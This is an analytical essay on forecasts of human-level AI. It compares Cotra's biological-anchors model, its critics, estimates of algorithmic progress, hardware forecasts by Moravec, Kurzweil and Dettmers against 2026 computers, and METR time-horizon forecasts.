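The simplest version uses a human lifetime. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn a profession, then

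10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A computer that matches the brain's speed would also need 32 years to do this much computation. Finishing in 100 days requires 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 120 times the brain's speed, so even on this low estimate, training this fast becomes possible about seven doublings after hardware parity.

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If training human-level AI took only as much computation as a brain performs in a human lifetime, it would have needed about ten times that amount. Cotra gave this possibility little weight and based most of her forecast on networks that learn far less efficiently than children do.

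### The six anchors

Cotra began with the speed at which a transformative model would run. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's report, and multiplied it by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than evolution's. She then estimated training compute with the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model does per "subjective second" (a second of experience at human pace), about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A network with P parameters needs K × P^α training examples, where K and α come from experiments on smaller networks. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience each example takes, meaning how long the model must act, on average, before anyone can tell whether a change to its parameters made it better or worse.

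To estimate the number of parameters, P, from F, Cotra considered how much computation a network does per parameter each second. Networks typically do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expected 0.1 to 10 runs a second to be enough. For comparison, synapses carry a spike 0.1 to 2 times a second, and people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. The ranges for FLOP per parameter and runs per second together allow 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

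She was least certain about H, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer-service calls illustrates the low end. A call lasts minutes, but the model mostly has to learn to write sensible sentences, and it gets feedback on that with each word it predicts. At the high end, some abilities that matter for changing the world may have been tuned by natural selection over whole generations, because their benefits take years to appear.

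The choice moves the median estimate of training compute from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the lower figure corresponds to 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or about 30 million years. That is a million times what a person gets by the age of 32, which accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between the lifetime estimate and the lowest neural-network estimate. The tenfold allowance for running speed accounts for the seventh.

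Cotra's other two anchors also come from biology. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Such a model would still run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so it would use each parameter far more intensively than any ordinary network. The evolution anchor assumes that developers must repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed criticisms of this anchor in 2023, describe the anchor as the computation done by all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans.

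| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing up to about age 32 | 10²⁴, before adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | between the short and long figures | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
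| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI, the other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. Cotra also lowered the probability of the smallest amounts of computing, which were already close to what developers could afford.

An error in the brain estimate matters more here than in a forecast of hardware parity. In the neural-network anchors, a larger brain estimate raises both F and P. More parameters need more examples, so training compute grows as the brain estimate to the power 1 + α. If α is 0.8, a brain estimate ten times higher raises training compute 63-fold in these anchors, but only tenfold in the lifetime anchor.

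### From training compute to 2052

Cotra needed three growth rates to convert an amount of computing into a year. She assumed that the computing a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. All three trends would eventually level off. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2022 that the resulting probability of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

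*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the distribution of training compute, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but relatively little on the three growth rates. Cotra acknowledged this when she released the draft, calling the numbers "very much in flux". Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, still described hers on his blog Cold Takes as the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of.

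She published a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs, along with a conservative and an aggressive forecast. The table roughly calculates the effect of each input. Her three rates together give growth of about 2.4-fold a year from 2025, so each order of magnitude takes 2.6 years. The table uses those rates without any levelling off, and its last three rows assume that ten orders of magnitude remain.

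| Change in one input | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Long horizon instead of short | 18 years later |
| Brain estimate ten times higher, neural-network anchors (α = 0.8) | 5 years later |
| Budget ten times larger throughout | 2.6 years earlier |
| Price-performance doubling every 2 years instead of 3 | 3 years earlier |
| Algorithms halving the requirement every 2 years instead of 3 | 3 years earlier |
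| Algorithms halving it every 8 months instead of 3 years | 13 years earlier |

Algorithmic progress looks like one of the least important inputs within the range that Cotra thought likely, and becomes one of the most important only at values well outside that range. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism. He thought the report was overconfident because it used single fixed rates for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of probability distributions.

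### Whether the brain's computing is relevant

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge, and only the first of these appears on a graph. He argued that nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison of computing power only because they know less about computation.

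Yudkowsky also argued that the error is predictably upward. As knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way to build a mind needs less and less computation, so an estimate based on an inefficient method will usually turn out too high. Around 2006 someone had estimated that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and took this as a sign that AI was far away. Yudkowsky thought the figure was so high because the method required no idea of how to design a mind, which was also its main attraction. Cotra's networks with 300 trillion parameters seemed to him another example.

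Hardware differences also suggest that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A machine that does 1,000 steps one after another can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps, but the reverse is often impossible, because some steps need the result of the one before.

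The comparison with 20 watts goes too far. A computer's power consumption is a very poor guide to what it can calculate, whereas the performance of neural networks has improved fairly regularly with the computing used to train them. That regularity is a reason to measure progress in FLOP, but Yudkowsky's objection still stands because it doesn't tie the human level to any particular number of FLOP.

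His appeal to "Platt's law", the joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, was less well supported. Cotra's median forecast was for about thirty years, but Moravec's 1988 forecast was for 22 years and Kurzweil's 2005 forecast was for 24.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful. He read it as an estimate of when developers could afford to train a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020 if nothing better came along, not as a prediction that they would do so. If someone discovers a cheaper method, AI arrives sooner, so the calculation helps to limit how late it is likely to be.

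This reply answers the objection about unknown future methods, but it weakens the forecast's claim. If methods that need less computing power are likely, and the calculation leaves out the large savings, its 50% date is later than the real median. The limit also holds only if the method that needs more computing power would work, and Cotra's 10% probability that all the anchors are too low is a guess about whether it would.

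### What the forecast got wrong

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. She had lowered her bar to AI that could automate AI research, and she thought training with short horizons might be enough to reach it.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and judged most of its premises correct. Progress since 2020 has come largely from building data centres, and researchers can express better algorithms as a multiple of computing power, as Cotra did. But he no longer found the 2050s plausible as a central date, mainly because Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress at 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%. Combined with her figures for hardware and spending, that estimate implied that "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew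 10.7-fold a year.

The 30% figure came mainly from one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computing than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, a halving about every 16 months. Grace's survey of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then slowed the rate further, because these were narrow tasks that many researchers could work on directly, and a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once. That adjustment went in the wrong direction. The image test was easy by 2019, and Alexander cites later research in which algorithmic progress differs tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more remains to improve.

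Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI as twelve orders of magnitude, and from that figure we can calculate how far each correction moves the date. The dates in the first column below assume constant growth from 2020. Those in the second assume that growth in physical computing slows after 2025 to 1.9-fold a year, the rate implied by Cotra's assumptions about prices and budgets.

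| Growth rates | Constant growth | Slower growth of computing after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2042 | 2049 |
| Physical computing corrected (3.6-fold a year instead of 2.8) | 2038 | 2048 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected (3-fold a year instead of 1.3) | 2033 | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 2032 | 2034 |

The second column is the better guide to Cotra's model because it starts close to her published median of 2052. Correcting algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 14 years, and correcting the growth of computing up to 2025 brings it forward by one. About seven of the 14 years come from her decision to slow the rate of algorithmic progress she had found, since the unadjusted 16-month halving time would have given a date of 2042. The other seven come from the choice of an easy task.

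Some of the review's figures need care. It gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's estimate was about 10⁴¹. It also cites John Crox's 2025 recalculation of a successor to her model. The economist Tom Davidson published that successor in 2023, adding AI systems that speed up AI research. Alexander writes that it puts human-level AI in 2030 with measured growth rates, but those rates alone moved Crox's date only from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift to 2030 came from Crox's judgement that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, a share that is hard to measure. That judgement reduced the computing needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

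Alexander also treats Cotra's horizon lengths as if they were the "time horizons" from the research group METR, which measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He concludes that AI has already passed the anchor based on seconds. But Cotra's horizon describes how quickly feedback comes during training, and a model that learns from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks, a distinction she makes in her customer-service example. The success of today's systems on tasks lasting hours could therefore mean that the short-horizon anchor was closer to the truth than she thought, which would lower the computing required rather than raise it. Alexander thinks the choice of anchors made little difference to the forecast, because the highest and lowest largely cancelled out.

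David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, found another weakness, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reported. Cotra estimated that human designs are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than nature's, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they can't show how good AI algorithms were in 2020, when the model starts counting algorithmic progress. At Cotra's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, an error of 2.5 orders of magnitude would shift the date by six and a half years.

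Yudkowsky had expected researchers to find a new approach well before the 2050s, but as of early 2026 Alexander thought that no such shift had occurred. The existing approach had improved faster than Cotra expected. One of Yudkowsky's arguments had, however, correctly singled out the forecast rate of algorithmic progress. He pointed out that halving the computing requirement every two to three years amounts to only a fiftyfold gain between 2006 and 2021. That would mean researchers could have matched any AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and fifty times as much computing, which he found absurd. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed how little research supported the algorithmic forecast, though his main complaint was about the reliance on Moore's law.

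### Algorithmic progress as extra growth

The rate that replaced Cotra's comes mainly from work at Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

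Better algorithms have reduced the cost of running models at a similar rate. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues cited in *February 2026 News* (2026), put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore grew about 1.8-fold, but this figure measures how well whole systems use their chips, which depends on more than algorithms.

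Another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in computing. They tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models and, after adding others from the literature, could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Most of the difference came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. If so, a developer with a small budget would see much slower progress, and part of the algorithmic gain would stop if training runs stopped growing.

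In the date formula, a better algorithm has the same effect as a faster computer. Growth rates measured in orders of magnitude per year add up, so the time to close a gap of G orders of magnitude becomes

T = G / (h + s + a)

where h is the growth in computing per dollar, s the growth in spending and a the algorithmic progress. The gap has to be the one between today's computers and what today's programs would need. If current methods use 100 times as much computing as a brain to do the same work, the forecaster must add two orders of magnitude to G before counting any improvement.

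The next table shows how *a* affects a gap of five orders of magnitude, assuming a constant budget and price-performance that doubles every 1.7 years.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Combined doubling time | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware alone | 20 months | 28 |
| 1.3-fold | Cotra, 2020 | 12 months | 17 |
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 10 months | 14 |
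| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 8 months | 11 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, running cost | 5.5 months | 8 |
| 5.3-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 4 months | 6 |

At threefold a year, algorithms contribute nearly three times as much as hardware, so uncertainty about them matters more than uncertainty about chips. Current estimates suggest this gap will close in 6 to 14 years. They also reflect how quickly researchers reduced the computing power needed for known tasks. A forecast of human-level AI needs the rate for tasks that no program can yet do, which researchers can measure only after a program succeeds.

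## How the forecasts compare with the computers and AI of 2026

Several of the dates Moravec and Kurzweil gave for brain-level hardware have passed, so we can check them. The table covers only hardware, because a forecaster can be right about computers but wrong about what they will be able to do. For $1,000 machines, it uses late-2026 prices, not adjusted for inflation, and lists two speeds, one for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and one for the 4-bit arithmetic that some AI programs can use.

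| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Predicted year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer | About 2010 | Early: 10¹³ by 2002, 10¹⁴ by 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer | About 2008 | On time |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | On time for speed, far short on memory |
| Moravec, 2009 | 10¹⁴ | Home computer | 2029 to 2039 | Early for speed |
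| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Late: still 20 times too slow in 4-bit, 670 times in 32-bit |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer | About 2010 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2020 to 2023 | Late: still 10 times too slow in 4-bit, 330 times in 32-bit |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 1.075 × 10²¹ | Fastest supercomputer | 2037, 2053 or 2078 | About 2059 on his benchmark; already reached by AI data centers at peak 8-bit speed |

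The supercomputer forecasts did well. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ in 2011, a year after Kurzweil's date.

Moravec's 1998 forecast for cheap machines also did well, at least on speed. Grace converts his 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using Sandberg and Bostrom's relationship between the two units. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card is about that fast, and it sold for $699 in late 2022, according to Engadget's *Whether it's Black Friday or a CEO scandal* (2026).

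By then Moravec had become more pessimistic. Grace quotes him writing in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, that a home computer could do about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. The gap was 13.3 doublings, so his forecast implied one doubling every 18 to 27 months. The gap closed in about thirteen years, or one doubling a year, largely because the cheapest arithmetic moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards.

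Moravec thought that matching the brain would take memory as well as speed. He noted that useful computers have about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 10¹⁴ bytes. The RTX 5080, a newer card, has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of that total. At the $3 a gigabyte that Asterisk gave for ordinary memory, 10¹⁴ bytes would cost $300,000.

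### What $1,000 buys in late 2026

The RTX 5080 has 10,752 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. Each can do two operations per tick of a clock that runs at 2.62 billion ticks a second:

10,752 × 2 × 2.62 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic

TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5080 price drops below MSRP in this Black Friday Deal* reports that the RTX 5080 cost $949 in a November 2025 sale. A year later the best price in a week of sales was $1,799, according to Tom's Hardware's *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week* (2026), and most sellers wanted $2,000 or more. AI data centers had bought up the memory that such cards need. So $1,000 bought about 5.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in November 2025 and about 3 × 10¹³ in November 2026. A buyer with $1,000 could still get the smaller RTX 5070, which TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card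 deals* (2026) lists at $900 without a computer.

Low-precision arithmetic gives a much higher figure. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the RTX 5080 with 4-bit numbers, assuming that half of those numbers are zeros the chip can skip. That is at most 10¹⁵ operations a second for $1,000. This figure is probably the fairer one to compare with Kurzweil's estimate, because he was counting the simple calculations in a neural network's connections.

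Kurzweil's growth formula, from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2026. The actual speed is 100 times lower in 4-bit arithmetic and about 3,300 times lower in 32-bit. The formula gives those lower speeds for about 2020 and 2015, respectively, so computing per dollar is seven to twelve years behind his forecast.

Slow growth explains most of the shortfall. Between 2016 and 2025, Nvidia's data-center chips fell about twentyfold behind the formula. Over the following year, computing per dollar should have doubled under the formula, but the price of the RTX 5080 doubled, which halved its computing per dollar and added another factor of four. The combined factor of about 80 is close to the hundredfold shortfall in 4-bit arithmetic, though the comparison is rough because it mixes data-center chips with a gaming card. Inflation matters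 much less, since US consumer prices have roughly doubled since the late 1990s and using the dollars of that time would only halve the gap.

If computing per dollar goes back to doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2032 with 4-bit numbers or 2041 with 32-bit ones. That is 9 to 18 years later than the formula's date of 2023. But in his 2024 book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. By that estimate, his forecast has already been met in 4-bit arithmetic, where $1,000 buys ten times the brain's computing power, but not in 32-bit, where it buys a third.

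### Dettmers on his own benchmark

On HPCG, the benchmark Dettmers chose, the record has doubled about every 2.1 years since 2015. LineShine's 22 petaflops was still the record in November 2026 (Qazinform, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*, 2026). Dettmers's slow, middle and fast growth rates would have given about 7, 40 and 830 petaflops by now.

His brain estimate is still 49,000 times LineShine's score, a gap of 15.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 2.1 years, the fastest supercomputer would reach his estimate in about 2059, six years after his middle date and 19 years before his last date.

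The new date depends on which years we use to measure growth. In one passage Dettmers dates Tianhe-2's score to July 2013 rather than 2015, which raises the doubling time to 2.5 years and moves the date to 2065. Growth has been much slower since Japan's Fugaku reached 16 petaflops in 2020, with the record rising by less than 40%. Extrapolating from those six years alone would put parity after 2200.

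Dettmers also called power consumption the biggest hurdle. Tianhe-2 used 24 megawatts. LineShine uses 42, according to Tom's Hardware, which is less than twice as much power for an HPCG score 38 times as high. Dettmers doubted that anyone could justify giving a supercomputer its own power plant. He has been right so far about government supercomputers, but AI companies have been willing to pay for far more power.

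### The largest AI data centers

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data center by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing hardware at about 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has a larger power capacity but less computing power.

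Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its dashboard put the largest site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. An earlier Epoch AI projection gave Colossus 2 about 1.1 million from July. The lower figure fits better with ITPro's combined count of 2.1 million for Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. The largest site therefore has a peak speed of 1.1 to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2.2 to 3 × 10²¹ at 8 bits.

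Both ranges exceed Dettmers's brain estimate, eleven years before his earliest date. At the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs, the site sustains 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is close to his estimate. In 16-bit arithmetic it sustains about half his estimate, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months.

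The fastest computer has already matched Dettmers's estimate by one measure but won't match it by the other until about 2059. The two speeds differ by five orders of magnitude. The table breaks down that difference, starting from LineShine's HPCG score.

| Change | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|
| LINPACK instead of HPCG, on the same machine | 100 |
| El Capitan's mixed-precision score instead of LineShine's LINPACK score | 7.6 |
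| 946 megawatts of hardware instead of El Capitan's 30 | 32 |
| Newer chips, 8-bit numbers, and peak instead of measured speed | 4 to 6 |

The size of the site explains only a factor of 32. Most of the remaining difference depends on which operations we count, and the AI data center is the better match for Dettmers's convolutional neurons. HPCG would be the better measure if brain-like programs spent nearly all their time waiting for memory. It is also unclear whether a site counts as one computer. Epoch AI notes that a site's owner can divide it among several users, and Colossus 2 serves at least three companies.

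We can also separate Dettmers's error about growth from his choice of starting point. The peak speed of today's largest site is about 22 doublings above Tianhe-2's HPCG score. Six of those doublings come from his choice of starting point, because Tianhe-2 already reached 34 petaflops on LINPACK. The other sixteen came over eleven years, one every eight months, from higher spending, better chips and shorter number formats. His slowest growth rate allowed for fewer than four doublings in that time.

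### Why hardware cannot test the brain estimate

Moravec correctly forecast the decade in which a $1,000 machine would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second, but that doesn't show whether 10¹⁴ is enough to match a brain. If he had estimated 10¹² or 10¹⁶, the same price curve would have given a different date, and his price forecast could have been just as accurate.

Only the abilities of AI can test the brain estimate, and they can more easily show that it is high enough than that it is too low. If a program running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do everything a person can, 10¹⁵ would be enough. If AI running at 10²¹ FLOP/s still falls short, the brain estimate may be too low, or nobody may have found the right program.

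Grace argued in 2015 that if computers passed every existing estimate of the brain's computing power and nothing happened, we could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. Those estimates gave dates for affordable brain-level hardware that spanned about half a century, and affordable machines are only partway through that range. She expected the computing for a spiking neural network, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, to cost $100 an hour by 2027, but at a doubling time of 1.7 years the price would not fall that far until about 2032.

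The largest machines perform around 10²¹ operations per second. That exceeds every estimate by Moravec, Kurzweil, Drexler or Carlsmith of what it takes to match a brain's abilities, and Carlsmith put the chance of needing more at under 10%. If the strong form of the hardware argument is right, and human-level AI follows soon after the hardware, then it should arrive soon on these machines. Moravec might fairly answer that he meant machines cheap enough for ordinary researchers, but companies now spend billions on data centers mainly for AI, which he thought nobody would do.

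AI's abilities in 2026 are hard to place on one scale. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction a second, so even a toy computer is faster than a person at arithmetic. Language models have greatly extended what computers can do. The best can complete some software projects that take a skilled programmer two working days, but they fail at many others of the same length.

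We can roughly estimate how much computing such a model uses from the energy it consumes. SemiAnalysis measured about 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt for DeepSeek V4, a language model released in 2026, which is about two joules per token. Sharma assumes that AI hardware in ordinary use does about 10¹² FLOP per joule, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. A person speaks about 2.5 words, or three tokens, a second. At that pace the model uses about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and less than a hundredth of his estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

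This is evidence for low brain estimates, since it suggests that fluent language and a good deal of reasoning need less computing than most forecasters estimated for the whole brain. But models often generate thousands of hidden tokens before they answer a hard question, which raises the total. The abilities they still lack could also be the ones that need the most computing. Someone who thinks today's models are nearly human-level should favour a brain estimate of perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, while those who think the models are missing something fundamental can keep a much higher estimate or decide that operations per second are the wrong thing to estimate.

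### Forecasts based on task length

Many current forecasts avoid the problem by not using an estimate of the brain's computing power. They use the time horizon measured by METR, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The date formula is the same, except that a target task length replaces the brain estimate and the current time horizon replaces the starting point.

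In the spring of 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The time horizon doubled about every seven months in the years up to 2025, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
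|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |
| A hundred working years | 13.6 | 54 months | 95 months |

Counting from March 2026, AI would reach tasks a working year long in mid-2028 or the spring of 2030. A target ten times longer adds only one or two years, whereas a tenfold error in an estimate of the brain's computing power shifts a forecast by 5.6 years at the current growth rate of price-performance. The task-length forecasts look robust only because task length is growing so fast. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, calculates an even faster recent rate of tenfold a year. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizable share of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model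 learns from rewards for successful attempts.

The measurements are getting less reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, its time horizon could be any length beyond that of the longest tasks. If the true figure in March was 64 hours rather than 16, every date in the table moves earlier by two doubling times, or 8 to 14 months.

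Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of analysis and tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and it reports that results are becoming more sensitive to such analysis choices as models master the tasks. At a four-month doubling time, 20% equals only about five weeks of progress. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made measured progress faster even though the models were the same.

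The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the time horizon in a model that resembles Cotra's. The model forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the original version, the group chooses a time horizon long enough for this, estimates how much effective compute would produce it, and works out when a company will have that much. The forecast date still depends on computing power, but the amount needed is estimated from task length instead of from the brain.

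The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's new set of tasks. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. In addition to task length, it considers how much AI speeds up its developers' work and how much revenue it earns. Both measures are closer to what is being forecast than a test that is nearly too easy for current models, although revenue also depends on prices and competition.

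Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, is 2047. Combining the two expert figures gives about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

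Part of the difference comes from the panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, far more than writing software. But this higher threshold can't explain a difference of more than twenty years if the trend in time horizons continues. Even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, they would reach about twenty billion working years by 2050. The panel must expect the trend to slow sharply, or doubt that success on long software tasks will carry over to other work. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
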